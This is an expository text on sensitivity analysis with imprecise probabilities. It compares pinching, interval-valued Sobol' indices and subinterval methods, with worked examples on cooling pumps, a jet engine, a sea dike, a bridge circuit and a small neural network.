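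For example, suppose the three inputs in [0, 2] are independent and uniformly distributed. Each input has a first-order index of 0.243, each pair has an interaction index of 0.081, and the interaction of all three has an index of 0.027. These seven numbers sum to 1, apart from rounding. Each input's total index, which includes every interaction it takes part in, is 0.432. The three total indices sum to 1.30 because they count the interactions more than once, so even variance-based shares can sum to more than 100%. The calculation also needs the uniform distributions, which the intervals do not provide.

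*Uncertainty-based sensitivity indices for imprecise probability distributions* (Hall, 2006) extends variance-based indices to inputs described by sets of distributions, which avoids having to choose one distribution. Each input then has a lower and an upper index. The paper extends an index of the financial value of learning an input in the same way, and it introduces another index based on relative entropy, which compares one distribution with another.

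Schöbi and Sudret define interval-valued Sobol' indices for parametric p-boxes by computing the ordinary index for each possible setting of the parameters and taking the smallest and largest results. For A + B, with A uniform and B normal with variance 1, the first-order index of A lies in [0, 0.25] and that of B in [0.75, 1]. B therefore accounts for at least three quarters of the variance whatever the true parameters are, but ignorance about A widens the bound just as much as ignorance about B. Controlling B would do more to stabilize the sum, but studying either input would help equally in predicting the sum's distribution.

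### Faults in the indices for p-boxes

Hübler asked whether existing indices consistently separate ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) from variability (aleatory uncertainty). He proposed that an index for epistemic uncertainty should be zero when an input has none, positive when it has some, and barely affected by changes in variability. An index for aleatory uncertainty should meet the corresponding conditions.

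He tested the indices on y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is the interval [4, 5] and x₂ is normal with mean 8 and standard deviation 1, so all the ignorance comes from x₁ and all the variability from x₂. One proposal is to measure an input's epistemic effect by the width of its interval-valued Sobol' index. In this example the index is exactly 0 for x₁ and exactly 1 for x₂, so both widths are zero and the ignorance about x₁ goes undetected. The midpoints, 0 and 1, correctly show that the variability comes from x₂.

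Hübler also examined two indices that Wu and colleagues published in 2022. Their epistemic index is the proportional reduction in breadth, and it was correctly 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Their aleatory index is the reduction in the largest variance that fits inside the output p-box. It was 0.88 for x₂ instead of 1, and it fell from 1 to 0.72 as the interval for x₁ widened from 0 to 2, so greater ignorance about x₁ made the variability of x₂ look less important.

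Breadth is also a flawed measure, because it can understate an input's effect on extreme values. In one of Hübler's examples, y = x₁²⁰ + x₂, where x₁ is normal with a mean in [−0.5, 0.5] and a standard deviation of 0.2, and x₂ is normal with a mean in [1, 10] and a standard deviation of 4. The index based on breadth is only 0.02 for x₁, even though disregarding the uncertainty in its mean would lower the upper limit on the 99.9th percentile of y by about 15%. The term x₁²⁰ is tiny unless x₁ exceeds 1, which is likely only when the mean is high and x₁ also varies upward. Hübler therefore adds a third index for such combined effects.

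His own version of the breadth index also reverses the pinch, keeping the ignorance about one input and removing it from all the others. The score is the remaining breadth divided by the baseline breadth. For example, multiplying three inputs that each lie in [0, 2] gives a baseline of [0, 8]. Fixing two of them at 1 leaves [0, 2], so each input scores 25%, compared with 50% when only that input is pinched. The gap between the two scores shows how much the inputs interact.

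This version still fails one of his conditions on the Ishigami function, a standard test with three inputs: y = sin(x₁) + 7 sin²(x₂) + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin(x₁). Hübler expected the first-order index of x₃ to be zero because x₃ affects the output only by multiplying sin(x₁), but the index was positive because ignorance about x₃ interacts with the variability of x₁. Someone planning research may not consider this a fault, since research can't reduce the variability of x₁, and learning about x₃ would still narrow the bound.

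### Pinching and Sobol' indices on a jet engine

*Mixed aleatory-epistemic uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis* (Kamariotis, Antinori and colleagues, 2019) applied both approaches to a model of the air flows that cool and seal a jet engine's low-pressure turbine. The model had 63 uncertain inputs. Twelve were pressures and temperatures that vary with ambient conditions and between engines, modelled with normal distributions. The other 51 were dimensions of parts, known only within manufacturing tolerances. The output was the sum of three air flows, as a percentage of the main gas flow.

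For the bounding analysis, the team treated the 51 dimensions as intervals. They sampled 200 combinations of dimensions and ran the model 200 times for each, which took almost ten hours. The average flow ranged from 1.19% to 1.62%. They then fixed one dimension, the effective area of an orifice, at its midpoint, because they expected from engineering knowledge that this orifice controlled the largest of the three flows. Plots of the output distributions before and after the pinch showed a much narrower spread, but the team did not calculate a percent reduction or pinch any other input. They considered pinching useful for a qualitative assessment but said its sensitivities lack a clear interpretation.

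For the Sobol' analysis, they gave each dimension a uniform distribution over its interval. They averaged the output over the twelve varying inputs and calculated how much of the remaining variance each dimension explained:

S_i = Var(E[M | X_i]) / Var(M),

where M is the average flow for a given set of dimensions. Averaging first removes natural variability, so the index concerns only what measuring the parts could reveal. The first-order and total indices were the same, which indicates that the dimensions did not interact. Indices for the variance of the flow produced the same ranking as those for its mean, although Kamariotis had found completely different rankings for the Ishigami function in his master's thesis.

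The study does not test whether pinching and Sobol' indices rank inputs in the same order. It pinched only one input and measured the effect on the sum of the three flows, but reported Sobol' indices for two of the flows separately.

Without interactions, the two methods would probably have agreed on the order. If an output is a sum of independent terms whose ranges have widths w₁, w₂ and so on, fixing input i reduces the total width by a fraction w_i/Σw. If each term is also uniformly distributed over its range, its variance is w_i²/12, so its Sobol' index is w_i²/Σw². Both formulas put the widest term first, but the Sobol' index exaggerates the differences. For widths of 3, 2 and 1, pinching gives reductions of 50%, 33% and 17%, while the Sobol' indices are 64%, 29% and 7%.

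## How much the ranking depends on the value chosen

An analyst who pinches an input doesn't know its true value, so the pinch value is a guess. For the two cooling pumps, which one ranks first depends on that guess. Fixing the main pump's failure probability reduces the width of the risk range by 21% to 84%, depending on the value chosen within [0.01, 0.05], and fixing the backup's reduces it by 16% to 79%. At the midpoints, the main pump ranks slightly ahead, at 53% against 47%, but with other values that fit the evidence equally well, the backup ranks far ahead. Ferson and Tucker list this arbitrariness among the known pitfalls of pinching. They also warn that when an analysis involves several interested parties, one could choose values that favour a particular result.

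An analyst can repeat each pinch with every value the evidence allows and report the range of percent reductions. If the lowest reduction for one input exceeds the highest for another, the first ranks higher whatever the true values are. If the ranges overlap, the order depends on which values are chosen.

### Ranges for the sum of two quantities

Ferson and Tucker searched for these ranges in their studies of A + B, where A is uniform with uncertain end points and B is normal with an uncertain mean. The table compares the ranges they report for the first five studies with the exact results.

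| Study | Dependence in the baseline | Pinched | Reported reduction | Exact reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent | A | 46.2% to 50.4% | 50% |
| 2 | Independent | B | 47.2% | 50% |
| 3 | Unknown | A | 0% to 65.6% | 0% to 66.7% |
| 4 | Unknown | B | 32.8% | 33.3% |
| 5 | Unknown | Dependence | 30.4% to 32.5% | 33.3% |

In study 1, the reduction is 50% whichever precise distribution is chosen for A, because the remaining breadth comes entirely from B's mean, which is uncertain by one unit. The reported spread of about four percentage points comes from the software's outward rounding, which adds more to the area when A varies widely and nothing when A is a constant.

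Study 3 differs because the dependence is unknown, so A's whole range adds to the breadth of the sum. If A has a uniform distribution of width w, the breadth is 1 + w, where the 1 comes from B's uncertain mean. The baseline breadth is 3, so the reduction is (2 − w)/3.

The evidence about A allows a distribution of any width from 0 to 2. Pinching A to the constant 5, which has zero width, gives a reduction of two thirds, while a uniform distribution from 4 to 5.5 gives one sixth. A uniform distribution from 4 to 6 gives no reduction. In that case the analyst knows A's distribution exactly, but A still varies over its whole original range and its dependence on B is unknown. A's natural variability therefore adds to the analyst's ignorance about the sum, which cannot happen when A and B are independent.

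The distribution chosen for A also affects the ranking. B's reduction is always one third when the dependence is unknown, because every possible B has the same shape and a different mean only shifts the result. A and B scored the same in Study 3 only because the distribution chosen for A had a width of 1. If A actually varies less than that, learning its distribution would narrow the bound more than learning B's, and if A varies more, less.

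### When the full range is hard to find

The search is easy for A and B because one or two numbers specify each possible distribution, but many p-boxes admit distributions of any shape. If an analyst knows only the minimum, maximum and mean of a quantity, no short list of parameters covers every distribution that fits, and a computer search can miss the ones that give the largest or smallest reductions. Ferson and Tucker call the range found this way an inner bound, since the true range of reductions may extend beyond it. An inner bound can make a ranking look more secure than it is, because two ranges that appear separate may overlap.

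The same problem arises for dependence. Study 5 covered correlations from −1 to 1 in a handful of families of dependence, with a warning that other families might give results outside the range found. For the sum A + B, the reduction is always a third, because the mean is the same however A and B are related, so assuming any particular dependence leaves a breadth of 2. This shortcut doesn't work for products and other formulas.

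An analyst faces a similar choice in variance-based analysis when the parameters of the distributions are uncertain. *Analytical Extraction of Conditional Aleatory Sensitivities Across Epistemic Space* (2026) computes Sobol' indices as functions of the unknown parameters, rather than at one assumed setting, using a single set of 5,000 model runs. The analyst can then see at which parameter values the ranking changes.

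### A sea dike with six uncertain inputs

Ferson and Tucker's main case study concerns a dike whose seaward side has a masonry facing, or revetment, to protect it from waves. They adapted a formula from earlier engineering work that subtracts the stress on the revetment from its strength:

Z = ΔD − H tan α / (M cos α √s).

The result Z is a safety margin in metres, and the dike fails if Z is negative. Four inputs are fixed quantities that the analyst knows only as intervals. The other two vary with the weather, and the analyst knows the family of each distribution but only intervals for its parameters.

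| Input | Meaning | What the analyst knows |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Relative density of the blocks | [1.60, 1.65] |
| D | Thickness of the blocks | [0.68, 0.72] m |
| α | Angle of the slope | tan α in [0.32, 0.34] |
| M | Model factor, for doubt about the formula itself | [3.0, 5.2] |
| H | Significant wave height, the average height of the highest third of waves | Weibull, scale in [1.2, 1.5] m, shape in [10, 12] |
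| s | Steepness of the offshore waves | Normal, mean in [0.039, 0.041], standard deviation in [0.005, 0.006] |

In a Weibull distribution, the scale sets the typical size of the values and a higher shape parameter means they cluster more tightly.

For a conventional Monte Carlo analysis, Ferson and Tucker replaced the intervals with uniform distributions (for α, they made tan α uniform) and set the parameters for H and s to the midpoints of their ranges. Ten million simulated cases gave a failure probability of 0.0000141, or about 1 in 71,000.

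The bounding analysis divided the p-boxes for H and s into 100 intervals each and combined them in all 10,000 pairs, assuming independence. Each pair has a probability of 0.0001 and gives an interval for Z. The pair with the highest waves and the lowest steepness, for example, gives a margin between −0.294 and 0.675 metres. No interval is wholly below zero, so the lower limit on the failure probability is 0. About 440 of the intervals extend below zero, which makes the upper limit 0.044.

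That upper limit is about 3,100 times the Monte Carlo estimate. Ferson and Tucker put the ratio at over 3,600, which doesn't match their figures. Without the assumption of independence, the upper limit rises to about 0.24.

A second-order Monte Carlo analysis drew the uncertain parameters at random 10,000 times and calculated a failure probability for each draw. The average was 0.000149 and the highest was 0.008, still less than a fifth of the bound. The bound is higher because it describes a case in which all eight unknown quantities (the four intervals and the two parameters of each distribution) take their most dangerous values. If each were independently and uniformly distributed over its range, the chance of all eight falling in the worst tenth of their ranges would be 1 in 100 million, so 10,000 draws would almost certainly not include such a case.

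Ferson and Tucker argue that such a combination is entirely plausible because the ranges represent ignorance, not random variation. They are right that we can't exclude it or call it a 1-in-100-million event from the intervals alone, but we also can't conclude from them that it should be expected.

### Which ranks survive every pinch value

Ferson and Tucker then pinched each input and measured how much this reduced the breadth of Z. They replaced each interval with its midpoint, and H and s with the distributions from the Monte Carlo analysis. They also searched for the smallest and largest reductions that any permitted pinch value could give.

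| Input | Reduction from the nominal pinch | Range over all pinch values |
|---|---|---|
| M, model factor | 53% | 41% to 60% |
| H, wave height | 23% | 15% to 30% |
| D, block thickness | 10% | 9.2% to 11% |
| α, slope angle | 6.5% | 3.8% to 9.1% |
| Δ, block density | 5.5% | 4.7% to 5.7% |
| s, wave steepness | 3.6% | 2.0% to 5.2% |

The model factor, M, ranks first whatever its value, because its smallest reduction, 41%, exceeds the largest for any other input. Wave height likewise ranks second whatever its value. For both inputs, the percentage reduction is much less certain than the rank. Fixing M reduces the uncertainty least when M is near 3.0 and most when it is near 5.2. M divides the stress term, so a low M magnifies the effect of the remaining uncertainty about the waves and the slope.

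Block thickness stays in third place by only 0.1 percentage points, since its lowest reduction is 9.2% and the highest for slope angle is 9.1%. The software's rounding shifted some of the results for A + B by several points, so a gap this small is weak evidence that thickness always ranks above slope angle.

The last three inputs have no fixed order. Block density has a higher nominal reduction than wave steepness, but steepness would rank higher if its reduction were near 5.2% and density's were near 4.7%. The slope angle could rank anywhere from fourth place to last. An engineer choosing between studies of these three inputs would do better to compare the studies' costs.

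The search covered single numbers and any distribution within the limits for the four intervals, but only Weibull and normal distributions for H and s. If wave heights follow some other distribution, the range of 15% to 30% may not hold.

### Why the model factor has a small derivative

The partial derivative is a more traditional measure of sensitivity. It is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed. Ferson and Tucker calculated the derivatives of Z as p-boxes. Wave steepness ranks last by pinching but has the largest mean derivative of the six inputs, between 4.5 and 11.9 metres per unit of s. The model factor, which ranks first by pinching, has one of the smallest, between 0.07 and 0.30 metres per unit of M.

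The two measures disagree because a derivative does not reflect how uncertain an input is. With all inputs at their central values, the derivative is about 6.8 for mean steepness s and 0.13 for the model factor M. But s is uncertain by only 0.002, while M is uncertain by 2.2. Multiplying each derivative by its input's uncertainty gives about 0.014 metres for s and 0.29 metres for M. The same calculation for all six inputs gives M 52% of the total, H 21%, D 12%, α and Δ about 6% each, and s 2%. These shares are close to the pinching results.

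Ferson and Tucker interpret the contrast as a difference between what to study and what to control. They recommend studying M, because it contributes most of the ignorance about Z, but say that altering it would have little effect on Z itself. For physical changes to the dike, they suggest the slope and block thickness.

M is a poor illustration of the distinction between study and control, though the distinction itself is sound. Derivatives with respect to quantities in different units aren't comparable, and one unit of s is 25 times its typical value. A 1% increase in M raises the margin by about 5 millimetres, twice as much as a 1% increase in s. Moving M from 3.0 to 5.2 raises the margin by about 0.32 metres, compared with 0.065 metres for moving the block thickness across its whole range. M represents doubt about the formula, so engineering work on the dike can't control it. Studying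 M would mean testing the formula, for example against the behaviour of real revetments.

### A narrower margin is not a narrower failure probability

The table shows the percent by which each pinch reduces the breadth of the safety margin. As with the flood wall, a pinch's effect on the far tail, where the dike fails, can be very different.

A calculation with the same inputs shows how different. Fix the steepness at 0.039 and set everything except M to its most dangerous value: Δ at 1.60, D at 0.68 metres, tan α at 0.34, and wave heights with a Weibull scale of 1.5 metres and a shape of 10. The strength of the revetment is then 1.088 metres, and Z is negative when H exceeds 0.598M metres. The probability of failure is

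P(H > 0.598M) = exp(−(0.598M/1.5)¹⁰).

If M is 3.0, waves higher than 1.79 metres cause failure, and the probability of failure is about 0.0024. If M is 4.1, the midpoint of its range, only waves higher than 2.45 metres cause failure, and the probability is practically zero.

Letting the steepness vary again, with a mean of 0.039 and a standard deviation of 0.006, raises both results because waves of low steepness put more stress on the revetment. The failure probability becomes about 0.043 at M = 3.0, close to the published upper limit of 0.044, and about 0.00006 at M = 4.1. The lower limit stays practically zero in both cases. Fixing M at its midpoint, 4.1, narrows the range of the failure probability by 99.9%, while fixing it at 3.0 does not narrow it at all. The same two choices reduce the breadth of the margin by 53% and about 41%, respectively.

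Repeating the calculation for the other nominal pinches changes the ranking as well:

| Input | Reduction in the breadth of Z | Reduction in the width of the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| M | 53% | 99.9% |
| H | 23% | 89% |
| α | 6.5% | 44% |
| D | 10% | 40% |
| s | 3.6% | 39% |
| Δ | 5.5% | 24% |

The top two inputs keep their places, but slope angle now ranks above block thickness. Wave steepness, which had seemed hardly worth studying, now has nearly as much effect as thickness.

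On this measure, no input keeps the same rank at every pinch value. The upper limit of 0.043 is the failure probability when every input takes its most dangerous value. Fixing any one input at that value therefore does not change the upper limit, and the lower limit is practically zero anyway. As a result, the range of reductions starts at 0% for all six inputs, and all six ranges overlap. M's first place is secure only when inputs are ranked by how much they widen the margin. Whether research on M would narrow the range of failure probabilities depends on what the research finds.

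### Averaging over the possible values

When the ranges of reductions for different inputs overlap, the analyst has no single score for ranking the inputs. Several methods therefore combine the results from many pinch values into one score.

*Subinterval Decomposition-Based Interval Importance Analysis Method* (Wang and Wang, 2020) measures the uncertainty of an output interval by dividing half its width by its midpoint. It fixes an input at many values, finds the smallest and largest uncertainty that remain, and averages the two. The input's importance is the proportional difference between this average and the original uncertainty. For the pumps, the pinch value cancels out, as it does in the log ratio, and the main pump scores 34% and the backup 26%. But this uncertainty measure is unusable when the output's midpoint is zero, which can easily happen with a safety margin that might be positive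 or negative.

Chang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Design optimization with variable screening by interval-based sensitivity analysis*, use every pinch value instead of the two extremes. They plot the lowest and highest possible output against the value at which the input is fixed, and draw a rectangle that encloses the plot. Their index is the share of the rectangle's area that is not between the two curves. For an interval input, this equals the average percent reduction in width over all pinch values, each counted equally. In one test on a function of four variables, the index ranked the variables in the same order as the Sobol' indices. In a second test, its ranking nearly matched that of the total indices.

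Ochnio and de Angelis (2025), in *Subinterval Sensitivity for High Dimensional Models*, replace the single values with narrow intervals. They divide the range of input i into N subintervals and calculate the output range for each one, leaving all the other inputs at their full imprecision. The index is

S_i = 1 − Σₙ w(x_i,n) w(y_i,n) / (w(x_i) w(y)),

where w( ) is the width of an interval, x_i,n is the nth subinterval, y_i,n is the output range it produces, and x_i and y are the full input and output ranges. With subintervals of equal size, S_i is the average percent reduction from N partial pinches, expressed as a fraction.

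Dividing the main pump's interval into [0.01, 0.03] and [0.03, 0.05] gives risk ranges 0.011 and 0.017 wide. Their average width is 0.014, compared with 0.019 originally, so the index is 0.26. The index is 0.52 with 50 subintervals and approaches 0.53, the average over all single values, as the number of subintervals increases further. Scores for different inputs are therefore comparable only if the analyst uses the same number of subintervals for each.

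Ochnio and de Angelis describe the method as non-probabilistic, but averaging over equal subintervals gives every part of the range the same weight, much as a uniform distribution would. The result therefore depends on the scale used to divide the range. With equal subintervals on a logarithmic scale, the main pump's index would approach 0.61 instead of 0.53, because more of the subintervals would cover low failure probabilities. Averaging makes the pumps easier to rank, but it doesn't make the ranking more certain, because the values being averaged still range from 21% to 84%.

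### A test on a small neural network

Ochnio and de Angelis tested their index on a neural network trained to approximate the cubic function t³ − 3t² + 2t + 5. The network has five hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive, and then rises linearly with the input. The uncertain inputs were the network's 16 parameters (ten weights and six biases). They let each parameter vary by up to 1 above or below its trained value, divided each range into 50 subintervals, and calculated the indices at 31 values of t from −2 to 4.

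They chose a network partly because each parameter appears only once in its formula. Simple interval arithmetic therefore gives exact output ranges, without the false widening that repeated variables cause.

For comparison, they computed total Sobol' indices, treating 8,192 samples per parameter as enough for stable results. The two methods agreed on the three most important parameters, judged by the highest index each reached at any t:

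| Parameter | Value of t | Subinterval index | Total Sobol' index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of unit 2 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Input weight of unit 5 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Input weight of unit 1 | −2 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

The subinterval and Sobol' methods ranked different parameters fourth, and some parameters also changed places at particular values of t. The Sobol' indices separated the leading parameters more clearly from the rest, as they do for a sum of independent terms. The subinterval calculation took about 300 seconds, half as long as the Sobol' calculation.

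Since nobody knows the correct ranking of the 16 parameters, agreement between the methods is only indirect evidence that either is right. In a second test, which had a known answer, Ochnio and de Angelis added a sixth unit that stays at zero for every t from −2 to 4, even when its parameters vary by 1. Both methods gave all three of its parameters an index of exactly zero, and the other results did not change.

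Analysts often have to use sampling instead of interval arithmetic because they can run a model but can't see its formula. When Ochnio and de Angelis tested the subinterval method this way, with 200, 400 or 800 random samples per subinterval, the indices seemed always to be higher than the correct ones, and parameters with no effect appeared to matter. Random samples rarely come near the extreme combinations of 16 parameters, so the estimated output ranges are too narrow. Chance differences between these ranges can then look like an effect of the parameter. The important parameters still stood out, but Ochnio and de Angelis advise against the sampled version for models with more than five inputs.

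Even with exact arithmetic, an input with a zero index can still matter. Take y = sin(2π(x₁ + x₂)), with both inputs in [0, 1]. Whatever the value of x₁, varying x₂ takes the sine through a full cycle, so y can still be anywhere in [−1, 1]. The same is true if only x₂ is known. Both inputs therefore score zero by pinching and by the subinterval index, although learning both would reduce the bound to a single number. Each input also has a total Sobol' index of 1 if the two are independent and uniformly distributed.

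## Fixing several inputs together and working back from a target width

Two inputs that each score zero can together account for the whole output range, as with the sine function. A simpler example is max(x, y), the larger of two quantities, with x and y each in [0, 1]. The output might be the time needed to finish two jobs done side by side, which is the time the slower one takes. Fixing x at 0 doesn't narrow the output range, because y can still be anything from 0 to 1, and the same is true of fixing y at 0 and leaving x free. Fixing both at 0 makes the output 0 and removes the whole range. An analyst who pinched only one input at a time might drop both from the research plan.

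For more than 50 years, statisticians have objected to varying one factor at a time because this cannot detect interactions between factors, according to mogp-emulator's *Discussion* of sensitivity analysis. Analysts still do it because their models are slow. *A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2009) describes the same constraint in risk analysis, where decision-makers also need to know whether a risk comes from factors acting separately or together.

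### Measuring an interaction

Ferson and Tucker suggest pinching several inputs at once to study interactions, though they list the handling of pairs and larger groups among the method's complications. If R stands for the percent reduction, the interaction between x and y is

I(x, y) = R(x and y together) − R(x) − R(y).

A positive interaction means learning both inputs reduces uncertainty more than expected from their single scores. A negative interaction means the two pinches remove some of the same uncertainty.

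The sign of the interaction can depend on the pinch values. Fixing x at x₀ leaves max(x, y) in [x₀, 1], which reduces the width by 100x₀ percent, and fixing both inputs always reduces it by 100%. The interaction is therefore 100 percentage points if both pinch values are 0, zero if both are 0.5, and −100 points if both are 1. In the last case, either pinch alone would have fixed the maximum at 1.

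The earlier product of three inputs in [0, 2] behaves differently. Pinching one input to its midpoint halves the width of the output, pinching a second halves it again, and pinching the third leaves a single number. Two pinches together reduce the width by 75%, but their single scores sum to 100%, so each pair has an interaction of −25 points. An analyst who added up the single scores would expect two studies to remove all the uncertainty, but a quarter of the original width would remain.

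For a group of three or more inputs, the joint reduction minus the sum of the single reductions combines the interactions within pairs and larger subsets. With all three inputs fixed, the difference is 100 − 150 = −50 points. The three pairs contribute −75 points, which leaves +25 for the interaction among all three.

### Searching through the groups

With k imprecise inputs, an analyst can form 2ᵏ − 1 groups, counting single inputs and the full set. Six inputs give 63 groups, ten give 1,023 and twenty give 1,048,575. Each group needs its own bounding calculation, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as k grows.

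A method that takes fewer calculations is to fix the input that narrows the bound most, keep it fixed, then fix whichever remaining input narrows the bound most, and so on. Ranking k inputs this way takes at most k(k + 1)/2 calculations, or 210 for twenty inputs. Unlike one-at-a-time scores, this ranking accounts for overlap between the inputs already fixed and those still imprecise.

But it can miss inputs that help only when fixed together. Suppose a plant can restart after two repairs done at the same time, each taking 2 to 12 days, and then an inspection taking 1 to 5 days. The total is 3 to 17 days, a width of 14. The analyst can study only two of the three durations, and the pinch values are 2 days for each repair and 3 days for the inspection.

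Fixing either repair alone doesn't change the width, so the stepwise method fixes the inspection first, which reduces the width by 29%, to 10 days. Fixing either repair as well doesn't reduce it further. Fixing both repairs instead of the inspection would have reduced the width by 71%, to 4 days.

Working backwards finds the right pair here. The analyst starts with all three durations fixed and releases the inspection, because releasing it adds the least width. Neither direction guarantees the best group in every problem, but an exhaustive search can skip some groups. Since a valid pinch cannot widen an exact bound, adding an input to a group never makes the reduction smaller. If fixing a group doesn't narrow the bound enough, fixing only some of its inputs won't either.

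### Small inputs that matter together

Ferson and Tucker warn that several inputs that are unimportant individually may be important together. They raise this when discussing slow models, which analysts often replace with a simple fitted formula that keeps only the most important inputs. Leaving out minor inputs may be reasonable in an approximation, but it can make a bound too narrow. They prefer to simplify an input by replacing its p-box with the interval containing all its possible values, since this can only widen the result.

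In the dike example, fixing block thickness, slope angle, block density or wave steepness alone reduces the breadth of the safety margin by 10% or less. Fixing all four at their nominal values reduces it by about 26%, slightly more than fixing wave height, the second most important input. Fixing all four also narrows the range of the failure probability by about 89%, as much as fixing wave height alone does. An engineer who dropped these inputs because of their low individual scores would greatly understate the risk of the dike failing.

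### Pinching components and sets of components

In *Sensitivity Analysis for Systems under Epistemic Uncertainty with Probability Bounds Analysis*, Feng (2018) pinched single components and sets of components in a bridge circuit. The circuit has two parallel routes, each with a type 1 component followed by a type 2 component. A single type 3 component links the routes, so a signal can cross between them.

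The calculation uses a survival signature, a table that gives the probability that the system works when particular numbers of each type of component work. If one type 1 and one type 2 component work but the link has failed, for example, the entry is 1/2, because in half of the possible arrangements the two working components are on different routes. The table depends only on the circuit's layout, so Feng needed to compute it only once. The probability that the system survives beyond time t is

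P(T > t) = Σ Φ(l₁, l₂, l₃) × P(l₁, l₂ and l₃ components work at time t),

where Φ is the table entry, l₁, l₂ and l₃ are the numbers of working components of each type, and the sum covers every combination.

Each component's lifetime follows an exponential distribution, so the component survives beyond time t with probability exp(−λt), where λ is its failure rate. Feng gave the rate as an interval: [0.24, 0.50] for type 1 (components 1 and 2), [0.18, 0.55] for type 2 (components 3 and 4) and [0.21, 0.45] for type 3 (component 5). Raising any rate lowers the system's chance of survival, so two calculations give the bounds on that chance, one with every rate at its lower limit and one with every rate at its upper limit.

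The baseline area between the two survival curves was 0.2551. Fixing component 1 at a rate of 0.37 reduced it to 0.2112, a reduction of 17.2%, and component 2 gave the same result. Components 3 and 4 each gave 28.0%, and component 5 gave 5.0%. Feng then pinched four sets of two or three components:

| Components fixed | Joint reduction | Sum of single reductions | Interaction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
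| 3 and 4 | 55.3% | 55.9% | −1 |
| 2, 4 and 5 | 53.2% | 50.1% | +3 |
| 1 and 3 | 48.2% | 45.2% | +3 |
| 1 and 2 | 34.9% | 34.4% | 0 |

Fixing components 3 and 4 narrows the bound more than fixing the three components 2, 4 and 5. The interactions derived from Feng's figures are small, so the scores for single components would have ranked the four sets in the same order. The reductions from fixing each component alone sum to 95%, close to the 100% that fixing all five together must give. There is therefore little reason to search through groups for this circuit, but an analyst could not have known that without pinching some groups.

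Feng's published areas don't match his definition of the area as an integral over all time. For these rates, that integral is about 2.3, nine times the baseline he reports. Calculated over all time, the reductions are about 29% for component 3 or 4, 23% for component 1 or 2, and 6% for component 5. The components stay in the same order, but the published percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The result for components 1 and 3 is also uncertain because Feng's text gives component 3's pinched rate as 0.33 and his table gives 0.365.

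### Starting from the width a decision can bear

Rohmer (2021), in *Targeted Reduction of p-Boxes in Risk Assessments*, reverses the order of a pinching analysis. The output is an interval of failure probabilities whose width, W, can be too large to inform a decision. The analyst first sets the largest W acceptable for the decision, then finds how much the input p-boxes must narrow to achieve it.

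The cooling pumps show what the answer looks like. Suppose research narrows the interval for the main pump's failure probability by a fraction r₁ and the backup's by a fraction r₂, and each interval keeps its midpoint. The width of the risk range is then

W = 0.010 × (1 − r₁) + 0.009 × (1 − r₂).

If the decision can bear a width of 0.008, neither pump is enough on its own, because even an exact value for one of them leaves at least 0.009. Several combinations do work:

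- Fix the main pump exactly and narrow the backup's interval by a ninth.
- Fix the backup exactly and narrow the main pump's interval by a fifth.
- Narrow both intervals by 58%.

The full answer is the set of all pairs (r₁, r₂) for which W is at most 0.008. This is an excursion set, the set of points where a function is below (or above) a chosen threshold. With more inputs, each point is a list of reductions, one for each input, that together achieve the target. Unlike a ranking, the set includes partial reductions and accounts for interactions, because the analyst calculates W with all the reductions applied together.

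### Finding the set with few calculations

For the pumps, a formula gives the line between the combinations of reductions that reach the target width and those that do not. Most models have no such formula, so each combination requires a full bounding calculation. Trying every combination of ten levels of reduction for six inputs would take a million calculations.

Rohmer reduces this work with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses the widths already calculated to predict the width at other points. Each prediction comes with a standard deviation, which is usually larger far from the calculated points. If the predicted width is m, its standard deviation is s and the target is W*, the probability that a combination meets the target is

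P(W ≤ W*) = Φ((W* − m)/s),

where Φ is now the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The analyst starts with a few calculated points and uses the predictions to choose the next. Suppose the target is 0.008 and the standard deviation is 0.001. A combination with a predicted width of 0.015 almost certainly misses the target, so the analyst would learn little from calculating it exactly. If the predicted width is 0.0085, the chance of meeting the target is 31%, and calculating it exactly would help locate the boundary. The analyst adds the new result, updates the predictions and repeats the process until the boundary is clear enough.

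The approach saves time because the analyst only needs to know which side of the threshold each combination falls on. The predictions can still be wrong, and the more serious error is to declare a research programme sufficient when it isn't. The analyst can guard against this by accepting only combinations with a high probability of success, such as 95%, and by running the full calculation on the one chosen.

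### The dike and the frame

Rohmer tested the procedure on the risk of a dike failing and the risk of a frame structure breaking under lateral loads. In these two cases, a few tens of full bounding calculations were enough to estimate the required reductions. This suggests the method is feasible, but two cases are limited evidence about how the number of calculations grows as inputs are added.

The failure probability of Ferson and Tucker's dike lies between practically 0 and about 0.043. Suppose a decision requires a width of at most 0.01. If all the other inputs keep their full imprecision, research on the model factor M can meet that target by ruling out values below about 3.25, which removes only about a ninth of its interval of [3.0, 5.2]. Ruling out values near 5.2 does not help, because high values of M make failure less likely and the lower limit is already near zero.

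Research on wave height could achieve the same target by ruling out Weibull scales above about 1.38 metres, compared with the present limit of 1.5. Narrowing both inputs also works, for example by showing that M is at least 3.1 and the scale is at most 1.43 metres. Any combination meets the target as long as the lowest possible M divided by the highest possible scale is at least about 2.17.

But if the true value of M is 3.1, sound research cannot rule that value out, so no study of M alone would meet the target. The excursion set shows which findings would be enough, but not how likely they are.

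The target must also refer to the quantity that the decision depends on. hyriskR's *hyrisk demo*, a tutorial for a software package that includes pinching, analyses a variant of the dike whose failure probability lies in [0, 0.07]. Fixing the Weibull scale at 1.4 metres reduces the width of this interval by 57%, but the breadth of the safety margin by only 26%. This would meet a target of halving the uncertainty if the target applied to the failure probability, but not if it applied to the safety margin.

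An organisation may instead start with a fixed research budget. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues developed a two-stage optimisation that divides resources among a model's parameters to reduce epistemic uncertainty about reliability as efficiently as possible. They applied it to a spool valve, which directs fluid in a hydraulic system.

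## Computing the bounds before and after

Pinching k imprecise inputs takes k + 1 bound calculations if the analyst tries one pinch value for each input, and kn + 1 if the analyst tries n values for each. The dike's six inputs would take 7 calculations with one value each and 121 with twenty. Each calculation may run the risk model thousands or millions of times. The bounding analysis of the jet engine took almost ten hours. At that rate, pinching each of the engine's 51 uncertain dimensions once would have taken about three weeks.

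Some methods compute an outer bound, which is certain to contain every output the inputs allow but may be too wide. Others compute an inner bound from the outputs of particular inputs the analyst has tried, so it may miss the extremes and be too narrow.

### Interval arithmetic and repeated variables

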